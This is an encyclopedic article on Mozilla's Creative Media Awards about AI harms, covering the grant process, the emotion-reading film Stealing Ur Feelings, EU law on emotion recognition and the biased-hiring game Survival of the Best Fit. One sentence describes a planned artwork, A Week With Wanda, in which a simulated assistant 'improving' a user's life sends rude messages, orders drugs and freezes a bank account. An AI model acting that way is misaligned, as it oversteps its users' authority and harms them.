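# Mozilla's Creative Media Awards on AI, 2018–2020: Stealing Ur Feelings, Survival of the Best Fit and In Event of Moon Disaster

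## The awards: who paid, how winners were chosen and what they received

The Creative Media Awards were grants from Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox web browser, to artists and media makers for public works about the internet. Mozilla began the programme in 2017. In October 2018 and September 2019 it gave fifteen awards, worth $425,000 in all, for free online works about the harms of artificial intelligence. The fifteen include *Stealing Ur Feelings*, a film that reads the viewer's face, *Survival of the Best Fit*, a game about biased hiring software, and *In Event of Moon Disaster*, a deepfake of President Nixon. (A deepfake is video or audio in which machine learning makes a real person appear to say or do what that person never said or did.)

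Nearly all of these works concern machine learning, in which a programmer supplies past examples, called training data, and a procedure for finding patterns in them, rather than writing the rules directly as in ordinary software. The software then applies those patterns to new cases. One of the winners, the artist Kyle McDonald, built a game mainly on a collection of 13,000 photographs of celebrities with 73 labels, according to the Mozilla Foundation, Mozilla's grant-making arm. The labels include plain descriptions, such as "Blurry" and "Outdoor", and judgements about people, such as "Attractive Woman". Software that learns from these pictures will label a new face attractive if it resembles the faces that the labellers found attractive, and nothing in the procedure corrects for their taste.

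### From privacy to AI

The programme predates its focus on AI. According to the Mozilla Foundation's history of its fellowships and awards, Mozilla merged the two teams in 2017 as part of a reorganisation around what it calls the "internet health movement". Late that year it was inviting applications for "Creative Media Grants" of $10,000 to $35,000, for work on surveillance, tracking and hacking, with audiences mainly in Europe and Latin America. It gave two existing projects as models: *Data Selfie*, a browser add-on that simulated how Facebook interprets its users' data, and *Chupadados*, which mixed art and journalism about the tracking of women online.

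The awards switched to AI on 4 June 2018, when Mozilla called for projects on AI and machine learning. In *Mozilla Announces $225,000 for Art and Advocacy Exploring Artificial Intelligence*, Mozilla's commissioning editor, Brett Gaylor (2018), explained that biased algorithms, skewed data sets and broken recommendation engines could radicalise YouTube users, promote racism and spread fake news. He wrote that the public needed to understand how these affected everyday life, and that Mozilla thought art could explain them. Mozilla Foundation adopted its formal goal for AI only in 2019, so the first seven AI awards predate the plan against which evaluators later judged them.

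The awards were part of the NetGain Partnership between Mozilla and the Ford, Knight, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. Mozilla did not say how much each funder gave when it announced either round. Ford had been the first funder of a Mozilla fellowship scheme that began in 2015, and it also paid for the outside evaluation of the whole programme in 2020 and 2021.

### The rules and the committee

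In 2018, Mozilla told applicants that entries had to be free online, suitable for people without expert knowledge and respectful of users' privacy. The privacy condition mattered for at least two of the eventual winners, which depend on the visitor's webcam. Mozilla wanted works native to the web, such as videos, games, browser extensions and data visualisations. Applicants could submit a concept without a working prototype.

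Mozilla planned two awards of $50,000 and five of $25,000. Each included a $2,500 stipend for travel to MozFest, Mozilla's annual festival, leaving $47,500 or $22,500 for the work itself. Applications closed on 1 August 2018. A committee of Mozilla staff, current and former Mozilla fellows and, where available, outside experts scored each application numerically and then met to discuss the candidates. The committee judged the merits of the proposed approach and also considered diversity in applicants' backgrounds, past work and choice of medium. Mozilla did not name the committee's members in its announcements or say how many people had applied.

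According to Mozilla's *Keeping AI Accountable with Science Fiction, Documentaries, and Doodles (Plus $225,000)*, the seven winners of October 2018 came from five countries, and the sums matched the plan. Their works were due by June 2019. In May 2019 Mozilla put out a second call, for art about AI, media and truth. It named eight winners that September in *Examining AI's Effect on Media and Truth*, with works due by May 2020. This time the committee included former awardees. The narrower theme reflected Mozilla's view that platforms such as YouTube and Facebook amplify whatever keeps people clicking, even when it is false.

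| Round | Work | Maker | Country | Subject | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Stealing Ur Feelings* | Noah Levenson | U.S. | Emotion recognition from faces | $50,000 |
| 2018 | *Do Not Draw a Penis* | Moniker | Netherlands | Automated censorship | $50,000 |
| 2018 | *A Week With Wanda* | Joe Hall | UK | AI assistants | $25,000 |
| 2018 | *Survival of the Best Fit* | Alia ElKattan, Gabor Csapo, Jihyun Kim, Miha Klasinc | United Arab Emirates | Bias in hiring software | $25,000 |
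| 2018 | *The Training Commission* | Ingrid Burrington, Brendan Byrne | U.S. | AI's harm to public life, as fiction | $25,000 |
| 2018 | *What Do You See?* | Suchana Seth | India | Image captioning and bias | $25,000 |
| 2018 | *Mate Me or Eat Me* (later *Monster Match*) | Benjamin Berman | U.S. | Exclusion in dating apps | $25,000 |
| 2019 | *Truth-or-Dare Turing Test* (later *Bot or Not*) | Foreign Objects | U.S. | Software that passes for human | Part of $200,000 |
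| 2019 | *Swap the Curators in the Tube* (later *TheirTube*) | Tomo Kihara | Japan | YouTube recommendations | Part of $200,000 |
| 2019 | *An Interview with ALEX* | Carrie Wang | U.S. | Automated job interviews | Part of $200,000 |
| 2019 | *The Future of Memory* | Xiaowei Wang, Jasmine Wang, Yang Yuting | U.S. | Algorithmic censorship | Part of $200,000 |
| 2019 | *Choose Your Own Fake News* | Pollicy | Uganda | Misinformation in Africa | Part of $200,000 |
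| 2019 | *Deep Reckonings* | Stephanie Lepp | U.S. | Deepfakes of public figures | Part of $200,000 |
| 2019 | *In Event of Moon Disaster* | Halsey Burgund, Francesca Panetta, Magnus Bjerg Mortensen, Jeff DelViscio, MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality | U.S. | Deepfakes and misinformation | Part of $200,000 |
| 2019 | *Most FACE Ever* (later *Facework*) | Kyle McDonald | U.S. | Facial analysis | Part of $200,000 |

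For 2019 Mozilla announced only the total, an average of $25,000 per project, though the actual shares may have differed. These grants were small by Mozilla's standards. According to the Mozilla Foundation, all its awards in 2019 averaged $63,000, and fellowships ending that year averaged $117,000 in stipend and supplements.

Mozilla listed Kihara under Japan, but Engadget's *Mozilla project exposes YouTube's recommendation 'bubbles'* describes Kihara as an Amsterdam-based designer. This probably explains why Mozilla counted the Netherlands among its 2019 winners' home countries, although no entry in its list gives that country.

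### The other twelve works

At least nine of the fifteen projects reached the public: the film, the hiring game, the Nixon deepfake, *The Training Commission*, *Monster Match*, *Bot or Not*, *TheirTube*, *The Future of Memory* and *Facework*. Mozilla's award announcements describe the other six as plans. The 2018 call required free online access but did not specify for how long. A live chat game, which needs a running server and someone to play against, is harder to keep available than a novella on a web page.

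Two projects dealt with recommendation, the software that decides what a person sees next. *Monster Match*, by the developer Ben Berman and the designer Miguel Perez, was out by 29 May 2019, the date of The Next Web's *This game reveals the hidden racial bias of dating app algorithms* (2019). The player designs a monster, then swipes left or right on other monsters in a mock dating app. *This new game uses monsters to illustrate the pitfalls of online dating* (2019), by the biologist Madison Hansen, explains that the game is based on collaborative filtering, a method that real dating apps also use. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's choices from those of people with a similar record. If most early users who liked werewolves rejected zombies, a newcomer who likes one werewolf will see fewer zombies, without having expressed a view on them, and the zombies will lose a chance to meet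 someone new. The worry is that in real dating apps, early users' prejudice against an ethnic group can narrow the choices of later users who may not share it.

Kihara's *TheirTube* appeared in July 2020, two months after the deadline. The plan had been to show the YouTube recommendations of five personas, including a racist. The finished site had six, which Kihara based on interviews with real YouTube users: a fruitarian, a doomsday prepper, a liberal, a conservative, a conspiracist and a climate denier. A visitor picks one and sees that person's YouTube homepage. Kihara told the Mozilla Foundation that the project "went viral", with coverage from Austria to Japan. Because the code was open, other people could build on it. The Dutch public broadcaster NOS made its own version for a Dutch election and, by Kihara's account, found that YouTube recommended extreme views more than centrist ones.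 That reuse is firmer evidence of influence than Mozilla's statement that the project helped push YouTube's recommendations "into the zeitgeist". The six personas illustrate how much homepages may differ, but they don't measure how many real people have one like the conspiracist's.

Other winners let visitors try out classification software. McDonald's *Facework*, which premiered in the DocLab programme of IDFA, the Amsterdam documentary festival, casts the player as a worker in an imaginary gig-economy app. Each job calls for a certain kind of face, and the player contorts in front of the webcam until the software reports a match. Players earn tips for a good score and fall into debt after a bad one because the app charges a subscription. McDonald trained the underlying model on the labelled celebrity photographs, using a small, fast neural network from Google. The failures players encounter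 are therefore those of a working classifier, but they don't measure the performance of any commercial product, which may use other data and labels.

*Do Not Draw a Penis*, which won one of the two largest awards, was to offer a blank canvas and a synthetic voice that commented on the user's drawing ("nice landscape!"). If the drawing began to resemble a penis or another forbidden subject, the program would scold the user, take over the canvas and destroy the picture. In Suchana Seth's *What Do You See?*, visitors would describe an image in their own words before seeing the caption an algorithm had produced for it, so that the caption could not influence their description.

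Three projects were built around conversation with a machine. Foreign Objects, a New York design and research studio, first proposed a game of truth or dare, with text for the truths and a sketchpad for the dares. It released a simpler game called *Bot or Not*. According to the Mozilla Foundation, two players trade questions and answers in a three-minute live chat, and the user has to work out whether the other player is a person or a program. The game was online by 10 June 2020, when Vumetric's *Bot or Not?* (2020) reported on it. Joe Hall's *A Week With Wanda* was to last seven days, during which an AI assistant would set about "improving" the user's life and end up sending rude messages to friends, ordering antidepressants or freezing a bank account, all of it simulated. In Carrie Wang's *An Interview with ALEX*, the machine would be a personnel manager that judged candidates from their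 faces and speech while hiding the truth about the job.

*The Future of Memory* changed more than most of the fifteen works. Its makers had promised a toolkit for evading automated censors and an archive of censored material on a physical network of offline devices. By the time the Mozilla Foundation introduced the work, a fourth maker, Qianqian Ye, had joined. That version opens with a game in which the player is a moderation engineer at a fictional technology company who must censor content and decide how much of the work to automate. Players who finish it get the toolkit, which covers Morse code, newly invented Chinese characters and "Martian language", a kind of Chinese internet writing that replaces ordinary characters with odd-looking substitutes. Unlike most of the fifteen, this work was meant to be useful as well as instructive, and the two aims conflict slightly because censors can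 also read a published list of tricks.

Pollicy, in Uganda, planned *Choose Your Own Fake News* as a branching story in comics and audio about how retweets and comments spread falsehoods across Africa, and how those falsehoods play on gender, religion and ethnicity. Stephanie Lepp's *Deep Reckonings* was to be three clearly watermarked deepfakes of public figures facing up to the dangers of synthetic media. Unlike the other projects, *The Training Commission* has no technology for the audience to try. Burrington and Byrne wrote it as speculative fiction about a journalist in a society scarred by AI, and the Mozilla Foundation's *Creative Media Awards* lists it as a novella.

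### How Mozilla judged the programme

In November 2020 Mozilla commissioned Simply Secure, a design research organisation now called Superbloom, to evaluate five years of its fellowships and awards. The Mozilla Foundation later wrote that it had paused most of the programmes during the evaluation, which took nearly a year instead of the expected couple of months. The results, published on 4 October 2021, covered all the fellowships and awards team's work from the beginning of 2016 to mid-2020, when several of the 2019 winners were just launching their projects.

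Simply Secure's evaluators held 47 interviews and ran three surveys. Only five interviewees had held grants or awards, compared with 18 fellows, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Process* (2021). Most of the others were staff, funders or people at like-minded organisations. The groups add up to 52, the number of interviews given in another chapter of the evaluation. Some people belonged to two groups, which may explain the difference. The surveys drew 84 responses: 62 from past and present participants, of whom 26 had held awards, 15 from the wider community and seven from organisations that had hosted fellows. Simply Secure admitted that awards were underrepresented. It had emailed awardees several times with little success, and Mozilla did not have complete contact details for the people it had funded.

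Simply Secure had hoped to compare Mozilla's many schemes, which ranged from grants for open-source software to prizes for teaching ethics to computer scientists. Five interviews provide little evidence about any single scheme, and Mozilla Foundation's *Participant Experience* (2021) acknowledges that the sample was too small for the comparison.

The evaluation of the whole programme was favourable about what Mozilla funded but more guarded about the results. In *Executive Summary*, Ayana Byrd and Rankin (2021), two writers whom Mozilla brought in to extend the work, report that the programme advanced Mozilla's goals by investing in research, writing, art and code about the internet's role in society. In a further chapter, the Mozilla Foundation acknowledges that it was "too soon to tell" exactly how the funding advanced its goal for AI, and that more data and time were needed. Byrd and Rankin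 add that the main effects, such as shifts in public debate, are hard to measure and that Mozilla had collected its data inconsistently.

The examples of success show the same gap. The Mozilla Foundation credits one fellow's mapping tool with helping lawyers to overturn 22,000 convictions, and one grantee's wireless project with giving more than 150,000 people in Chattanooga internet access during the pandemic. Its example from the Creative Media Awards is Levenson's film, and the evidence is festival and museum showings, a related Mozilla campaign and Levenson's own impression of how viewers responded. The difference is partly because courts keep records of convictions, but there is no similar record of what visitors understood about AI before and after playing a game.

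"Measuring impact is hard," Superbloom wrote in its account of the project, adding that every funder struggles with it. It thought funders could still track individual stories and changes in public debate if they planned for this from the start of a grant. This advice came too late for the works of 2018 and 2019, but Mozilla later acted on it. In the 2023 round, each awardee had to write an impact plan with performance indicators and could test the work on users before launch, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Creative Media Awards*.

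### The retrospective and the missing call

Mozilla ran three more rounds of the awards. In March 2022, it announced $258,300 for ten projects on data governance (Mozilla Foundation, 2022). A year later, it gave eleven projects on responsible design between $15,000 and $30,000 each (Mozilla Foundation, *Announcing 11 Projects Exploring AI and Responsible Design*). These two rounds followed one in 2021. By then, NetGain had grown to ten funders.

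In a post in the summer of 2023, the Mozilla Foundation declared that the awards had "had the impact we desired". It said they had won an Emmy and Webby honours, drawn coverage in *Wired* and on NPR, and "engaged and educated thousands — if not millions" of people. Prizes and press coverage show how juries and journalists received the works. The audience figure concerns how many people saw them, but a range from thousands to millions is too wide to be an estimate. None of this evidence shows a measured change in what people know or do. In the same post, Mozilla advertised for a consultant, with a budget of up to $20,000, to help it find out how successful the programme had been. It planned a retrospective report on the years 2017 to 2022 that would be half storytelling and half audit.

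No finished retrospective has come to light, and the programme seems to have lapsed. Mozilla first expected to open the next call in early 2024, then postponed it to 2025. In June 2025 the Mozilla Foundation's list of past rounds still ended with 2023, and as late as September its awards page listed the next call for "early 2024". That November the foundation opened a different scheme, which funds people who make AI tools, whereas the Creative Media Awards funded art about them. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) committed $1 million over two years to ten projects that build AI tools to counter democratic backsliding, with $50,000 each to begin and a further $250,000 for each of two finalists.

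## Stealing Ur Feelings: a film that reads the viewer's face

*Stealing Ur Feelings* is a six-minute film by the programmer and filmmaker Noah Levenson. It runs in a web browser and uses the webcam to observe the viewer. The film is about emotion recognition, software that assigns a feeling, such as happiness or anger, to a person based on their face. Levenson won one of Mozilla's two $50,000 awards for the idea in October 2018 and released the film online on 23 September 2019.

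Once viewers switch on the camera, their faces appear in the film, often with virtual sunglasses or Snapchat-style dog ears. Footage of puppies, pizza, Kanye West and strangers speeds past while a narrator who sounds like an overenthusiastic YouTube teacher explains how software detects eyes and mouths and what companies could do with the results. *Noah Levenson’s interactive film shows the broken promises of facial emotional recognition* (It's Nice That, 2019) includes a still of a viewer in dog ears beside a box that rates the reaction to dogs as "0.001213 negative". The program uses such scores to choose the proportion of men and women the viewer might see in a dating app and the type of news the viewer might get, and to report any apparent racial bias. "Welcome to your new life as an input!" the narrator announces. The film ends with a downloadable scorecard that shows a decorated selfie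 beside the viewer's supposed tastes, income and IQ. It's Nice That printed one that lists an income of $42,831 and an IQ of 1.

Levenson wanted to reach young people without technical knowledge who would not normally follow a discussion of digital privacy. He made the film look like a vlogger's video and modelled its main trick on BuzzFeed personality quizzes, as he explains in *Stealing Ur Feelings*, the film's entry in MIT Docubase, the university's catalogue of interactive documentaries.

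### From webcam to scorecard

The browser passes the webcam's picture to a program that finds the face and marks points on it, called landmarks, around features such as the eyes and mouth. Levenson changed this software several times. According to the notes he published with the source code, he built and scrapped his own engine and experimented with another library. The September 2019 release uses face-api.js, a free open-source package.

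Next, the program scores the expression. A reviewer for Sloan Science & Film, who tried the work at the Tribeca Film Festival in spring 2019, saw running figures for seven emotions that moved whenever the software detected a change of expression. A similar browser project by the programmer Brendan Sudol, which also used face-api, illustrates how such scoring works. Sudol's model had learned from photographs of faces labeled angry, disgust, fear, happy, sad, surprise or neutral. As with McDonald's celebrity photographs, a high score means only that the face resembles the pictures with that label.

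To turn expressions into tastes, the program must match each expression to what is on screen at that moment. Rounding errors made calculating the playback position too imprecise, so Levenson hid coded information at the edge of the video picture for the program to read. The program can then condense the scores from the seconds when pizza was on screen into a reaction to pizza.

Each step is less reliable than the one before. Locating a face and the corners of its mouth is a measurement, and recognising a smile is a rougher one. A "positive reaction to pizza" is a guess about why the viewer smiled. The Sloan reviewer wondered what would happen if a viewer smiled at something off screen, or out of surprise, or because Kanye West reminded them of a brother. In Engadget's *An AR film explores the worst tech companies could do*, a reporter who doesn't much like pizza received a score of 0.547226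 for liking it. The same reporter scored well for enjoying the sight of their own face, after smiling at the funny masks the program had drawn on it. The method cannot be precise to six decimal places. The racial-bias score is even less reliable, because the strangers in the stock footage differ in more than race.

The income and IQ figures are jokes. Mozilla's *Introducing ‘Stealing Ur Feelings,’ an Interactive Documentary About Big Tech* calls them "tongue-in-cheek assumptions", and neither could be worked out from a record of smiles and frowns. Mozilla applies the same phrase to the pizza and Kanye West scores, although the program does derive those from the viewer's face.

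At Tribeca, Levenson tuned the software to label every visitor a far-right Republican as a prank. A large television above the installation displayed the "secrets" of whoever was using it, and he recalls in his notes that it was fun to watch journalists "freak out". Two of them reported the label as a real result of the software's analysis. Engadget's reporter listed "100 percent Republican" among the wild inaccuracies, and the Sloan reviewer wrote that Levenson had attributed the label to a smile at Kanye West. If every visitor got the same label, the smile had no effect on it, and the label is not evidence of how often such software errs.

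The online version is more private. Levenson told Scientific American, in *This Video Watches You Back*, that he had coded it to work in the browser and avoid saving information, so the data disappear when the viewer closes the window. This fitted Mozilla's condition that winning works respect privacy. The film ran much more smoothly in Google's Chrome than in Mozilla's own browser, Firefox, which at the time had only partly implemented a feature Levenson relied on.

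### What the company patents show

Levenson began by asking himself what was the most awful thing companies could do with the faces people show to their apps. He imagined them combining emotion scores with location or reading habits and selling the result. He then found that technology companies had filed patents on similar ideas. The film shows several of these patents, from Snap (the company behind Snapchat), Facebook and Apple, with their diagrams and registration numbers.

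Snap applied for the best-known patent in April 2015 and received it in August 2018. *Determining a mood for a group* (Chang, 2018) describes a system that starts with a request to monitor the feelings of people at an event. The system uses phone locations to collect messages sent from the event and looks for faces in the pictures. It marks points on each face, compares their arrangement with a database of expressions and assigns a number, such as a happiness of 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. It then combines the numbers into a mood for the crowd and displays it as a graphic. Variants break the mood down by demographic group or send it to the event's host.

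This resembles the film's method and is good evidence that Snap had thought about exploiting its users' expressions, but it is narrower than the film's scenario. The faces come from pictures that users have chosen to send, and the output describes a crowd. The narrator also talks of companies watching people through their phones as they scroll through Facebook, which the patent's claims don't cover.

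Companies also patent many things they never build, as Engadget and Business Insider pointed out. When Engadget asked Levenson whether companies were really spying on people this way, he replied, "Is it definitely happening? No," and added, "But maybe." Mozilla conceded at the launch that it was "not confirmed" whether big technology companies had started using such AI. It's Nice That left out this caveat and told its readers that Facebook, Snapchat and Google were patenting and using the technology "all the time".

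Snap has continued to patent in this area. Chang's *Determining a mood for a group* (2025) is a later grant in the same family, and Shaburov and Monastyrshyn's *Emotion recognition in video conferencing* (2023) covers software that recognises a customer's emotions during a video call. These patents are signs of commercial interest but don't show what the app does.

### Whether a face reveals a feeling

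Levenson advertised the film as an encounter with an AI "that knows you better than you know yourself", but much of its comedy comes from the AI misreading people. The warnings that AI can uncover people's secrets and that it misreads them seem to undercut each other.

In a MetaFilter discussion, *An Interactive Documentary About Big Tech, AI, and You* (2019), one commenter answered the slogan with "No it doesn't." Others reported that the program had misjudged their feelings about dogs, and one said it had given them an IQ of 24. Another commenter suggested that the warnings could be reconciled, since if a bank cancels a customer's credit card because its software labels the customer a dog hater, it hardly matters whether the label is correct. Levenson similarly told Engadget that companies which extract such data "market that data as truth".

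This answer works for the dating and news examples, where a false score can do as much harm as a true one if the company acts on it. It does not support the claim about secrets, because a wrong guess may keep someone from getting a credit card but reveals nothing about them. Scores too unreliable to judge one person may still be useful across a large audience, where random errors tend to cancel out. Levenson gave the example of Kanye West's tour bookers buying Snapchat users' combined reactions to decide where to hold concerts. Averaging would not correct a consistent error, however, such as misreading the faces of one ethnic group.

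How badly the software misreads people depends partly on how emotions relate to facial expressions, which psychologists have long debated. Emotion recognition draws on decades-old research into how people express emotions, according to Axios' *The perils of AI emotion recognition* (2021). Its simplest form assumes that each emotion has a characteristic facial expression. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds instead that people construct emotions from their situation and experience, so the same feeling can go with many expressions, and vice versa. In an interview quoted in *When they say an AI machine can read your face* (2020), Barrett said that the best technology could detect facial movements very well in ideal laboratory conditions, but not necessarily what they meant psychologically. The film makes this kind of inference when it detects a smile and announces that the viewer likes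 pizza.

Many companies have bought the technology anyway. The Conversation's *AI is increasingly being used to identify emotions* describes its use in hiring and in testing customers' reactions to products, from cereal to video games. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies offering it as a cloud service. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy rules by analysing emotions in the voices of customers and staff. Levenson was therefore right that many companies were reading emotions, though he could not show that Snap was one of them.

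### Emotion recognition in European law

The European Union's AI Act has since banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's *Recital 44* cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because expressions vary between cultures and situations, and even within one person. It adds that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor.

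No evidence links this ban to the film. The European Commission left the ban out of its original 2021 proposal, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes. The EU's data protection authorities called for a much broader prohibition in their joint opinion on the Act.

Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, identifying a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Levenson's program does both. The guidelines extend the workplace ban to recruitment, and monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify for the medical exception. The ban doesn't cover a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*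 explains, and it normally wouldn't cover a social media or dating app that scored its users' faces. The Act separately prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer sensitive characteristics such as political opinions, so a company that tried the Tribeca prank in earnest could be breaking the law.

The EU AI Act classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk. The obligations for this use now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the postponement is in force. The duty to notify people was not postponed. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* adds that they need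 not explain its purpose.

Snap's crowd-mood system would be hard to classify under the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Act's definition of emotion recognition as covering individuals and apparently excluding groups. The system in Snap's patent would judge the mood of a group, but by scoring each face separately.

### The petition to Snap

At the end of the film, an outline of lips appears with an invitation to smile. When the camera detects a smile, the browser opens a Mozilla petition. This is the only moment when viewers knowingly operate the technology. In *Is Snap stealing our feelings?*, Mozilla called on Snap to disclose whether its app already used emotion recognition. "We don't know," Mozilla wrote, and complained that Snap's privacy policy was vague enough to allow many uses of people's photos.

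Scientific American asked Snap about this, and a representative listed some of the company's privacy principles and policies but declined to give a public response. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that such policies rarely specify what data a company collects or how it makes money from that data.

Mozilla has not displayed a signature count on the petition page, which was still a sign-up form in March 2026. For *Meta*, a later petition about users who published their AI chats by accident, Mozilla does report more than 10,000 signatures and a warning screen that Meta briefly introduced in response. Mozilla would have had good reason to announce a similar concession from Snap.

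Snap's own documents do not answer the question either. Snap's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 21 September, explains that a dog in a saved photo may lead to advertisements for dog food, and that Snap may infer users' ages and interests. It does not mention emotions, moods or facial expressions. Snap promises not to use private messages between friends for advertising or recommendations, which would rule out the film's scenario for pictures sent that way, but it makes no such promise about public posts. On another page, Snap says that the software behind Lenses, its face filters, can find a nose or an eye but does not identify specific faces. This leaves the question open, because software can score a smile without identifying the person.

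A lawsuit led to more disclosure than the petition is known to have produced. Dale (2022) reported that in August 2022 Snap agreed in principle to pay $35 million to settle a class action in Illinois over face scanning in Lenses. The settlement required Snap to tell users in Illinois, in the app, how it might use faces, hands and voices to make its features work. The case did not concern emotions. Mozilla has meanwhile become Snap's business partner through its advertising company, Anonym, which works with Snap to help advertisers measure the results of their Snapchat campaigns.

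### Cost, audience and press

According to MIT Docubase, the film's budget was about $40,000 in cash and $96,000 in unpaid developer time, which put its total cost well above Mozilla's award. Levenson programmed the Tribeca version in six weeks. It was too demanding for an average computer, so he spent the summer of 2019 making it light enough for the web.

The film went on to documentary festivals in London, Montreal and Camden, Maine, and to exhibitions at Tate Modern and in San Francisco. In 2020 it won a Webby, an internet award, for best immersive documentary. CBC News, *El País* and the Italian broadcaster Rai 3 covered it, and it reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 104 comments. Brett Gaylor of Mozilla, which funded the film, recommended it to Boing Boing, which covered it under a headline about the "snakeoil 'science'" of detecting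 emotions from faces. MIT Docubase lists Gaylor as part of the film's team.

Neither Mozilla's launch announcement nor Levenson's notes give a viewer count. Most of the recorded reactions come from festival visitors, journalists and people on technology forums, so it is unclear how many of the non-technical young people Levenson had in mind saw the film.

### The dispute with the Financial Times

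In May 2021 the *Financial Times* published a browser game in which AI reads the player's emotions through the webcam. A few weeks later, in *The American Prospect*, Levenson accused the newspaper of copying his work. By his account, Aendrew Rininsland, a journalist at the paper, had asked to interview him in January 2020, praised the film lavishly and said it would feature heavily in a forthcoming story. Rininsland also asked which software libraries he had used, which struck Levenson as odd because reporters usually wanted to know why he had made the film. The story never appeared. Sixteen months after the first request, Rininsland wrote that his team's interactive piece would come out the next day and that Levenson's project had been "a big influence".

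Levenson noted that both works test the player's reaction to stock footage of animals (dogs in his, cats in the newspaper's), mark the end of a segment with a shower of bouncing emojis, and finish with a selfie surrounded by the player's emotional statistics. He had given no permission and received no payment. He conceded that this was perhaps not "exactly illegal", but called it "sleazy". He said he had agreed to an interview because he trusted journalists to report on his work rather than remake it.

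The *Financial Times* replied that it often cited other work in its reporting and that it had given Levenson "an appropriate credit" at the end of the piece. The credits contained a line saying that his site had inspired the project, and one of the paper's lawyers linked to the film on Twitter. Levenson complained that readers had to hunt for the credit, while staff publicly congratulated one another on the concept without mentioning him.

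Others had the same general idea by then. Axios had reported on Emojify, another browser game about emotion recognition, a month before the newspaper published its version. The emojis and the closing selfie are harder to attribute to a shared subject, and Rininsland acknowledged the influence in writing. The newspaper responded about the credit but did not answer the more serious charge that its journalist had used an interview to gather material for a remake.

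## Survival of the Best Fit: a game about biased hiring software

*Survival of the Best Fit* is a free browser game in which the player runs a start-up, hands its hiring over to software and is eventually sued for discrimination. The player is the employer who installs the software, whereas viewers of *Stealing Ur Feelings* face software that analyses them.

Four friends from NYU Abu Dhabi made the game. Gabor Csapo, Jihyun Kim and Miha Klasinc graduated in 2018, and Alia ElKattan was still a student when the team won one of Mozilla's $25,000 awards that October. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Survival of the Best Fit*, all four had taken a class called Politics of Code in 2017, where they learned that companies were using algorithms to recruit staff despite strong evidence that this can produce bias. In their project wiki, *Survival of the Best Fit* (2019), they say they wanted internet users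 to understand how developers' decisions shape algorithmic decisions. They launched the game in mid-2019, close to Mozilla's June deadline.

### A round of the game

TechTalks' *This online game wants to teach the public about AI bias* describes a typical round. The player has just raised $1 million from investors and needs to hire engineers. Each applicant is either blue or orange and has a CV that rates their skill, school, work experience and ambition. The player accepts or rejects them one at a time. The game also reports patterns in the player's choices. The blog post *how ai discriminates* (2019) gives an example in which the player had picked people with 14% more work experience than the average applicant.

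The investors then demand faster hiring, and the player soon falls behind. The company's engineers suggest machine learning software that will study the CVs the player has already handled and "copy your hiring decisions". The software needs more training data than a start-up has, so the player adds data from a large technology company.

Hiring becomes ten times faster, and the investors are pleased. Then highly qualified people complain that the software has rejected them, and reporters discover that the software is biased against residents of one city. A discrimination lawsuit follows, the investors pull out and the company closes. Short explanations of how the bias arose appear between the stages.

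### How the software learns to reject a city

The makers published code that generates the applicants. Rachel Roca and Emily Bolger of Michigan State University (MSU) adapted it for a programming course in 2024. They printed the results of one run in the *Data Generation Sheet* of MSU's department of computational mathematics, science and engineering (CMSE). The live game may use different settings, but the adapted code shows the full mechanism.

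The code creates 1,000 orange and 1,000 blue applicants and gives each one four scores from 0 to 9, for a maximum total of 36. It then labels each applicant employable or not. These labels represent the past hiring decisions that the software will learn from, and they favor orange applicants, who need a total of 16 to be labeled employable, while blue applicants need 23. The code also multiplies each total by a random factor, but the factor is too small to change any applicant's label.

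| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Average total score, out of 36 | 18 | About 13 |
| Total needed to count as employable | 16 | 23 |
| Employable in the printed run | 66.3% | 4.7% |
| Employable if everyone needed 16 | 66.3% | About 34% |
| Living in the mainly orange city | 90% | 10% |
| Applicants kept for the model's data | 1,000 | 500 |

The model receives each applicant's four scores and home city, but not their colour. Because 90% of each group lives in its own city, the city is usually enough to guess an applicant's colour correctly. This makes the city a proxy variable, a permitted piece of information that reveals a withheld one. In real job applications, a school or neighbourhood can reveal race in the same way.

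The model can discriminate by city without any concept of colour. Among the 1,500 applicants in its data, about 63% of those in the orange city are employable, compared with about 15% in the blue city. A procedure that searches for signs of employability will pick up a difference that large. The makers chose a random forest, which combines the results of several decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants with yes-or-no questions, such as whether their work experience is above 5. This forest has only five trees, each at most two questions deep, so an informative question about the city can strongly affect the result.

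The model learned from 1,200 applicants and then classified the remaining 300. It accepted 96, all from the orange city, and rejected the other 88 applicants from that city along with all 116 from the blue city. Scores mattered too, with accepted applicants averaging 6.1 for work experience and rejected applicants 3.1. The accuracy figure printed with the run implies that 82 of the 96 acceptances matched the labels, while the model rejected 51 people labelled employable.

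A proxy also harms some members of the favoured group. Because so few blue applicants are labelled employable, about four in five of the people with that label in the blue city are orange. A model that rejects everyone from the blue city also rejects these orange applicants, while a blue applicant with an address in the orange city has a better chance.

Roca and Bolger tell their students that they cannot compare the results by colour, because colour is not among the model's inputs. But the test data still contain the colour column, and a line or two of code would match it to the model's decisions. Likewise, a real employer that wants to check its hiring software for racial bias has to know the applicants' race, even if the software must not use it.

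### A flaw in the example

Blue applicants do badly partly because of the double standard and partly because the code gives them lower scores. Orange scores are spread evenly from 0 to 9 and average 4.5, while blue scores cluster towards the bottom and average about 3.4. The code implies that only about a third of blue applicants would reach the orange bar of 16, so roughly half of the gap between 66.3% and 4.7% comes from the lower scores and half from the higher bar.

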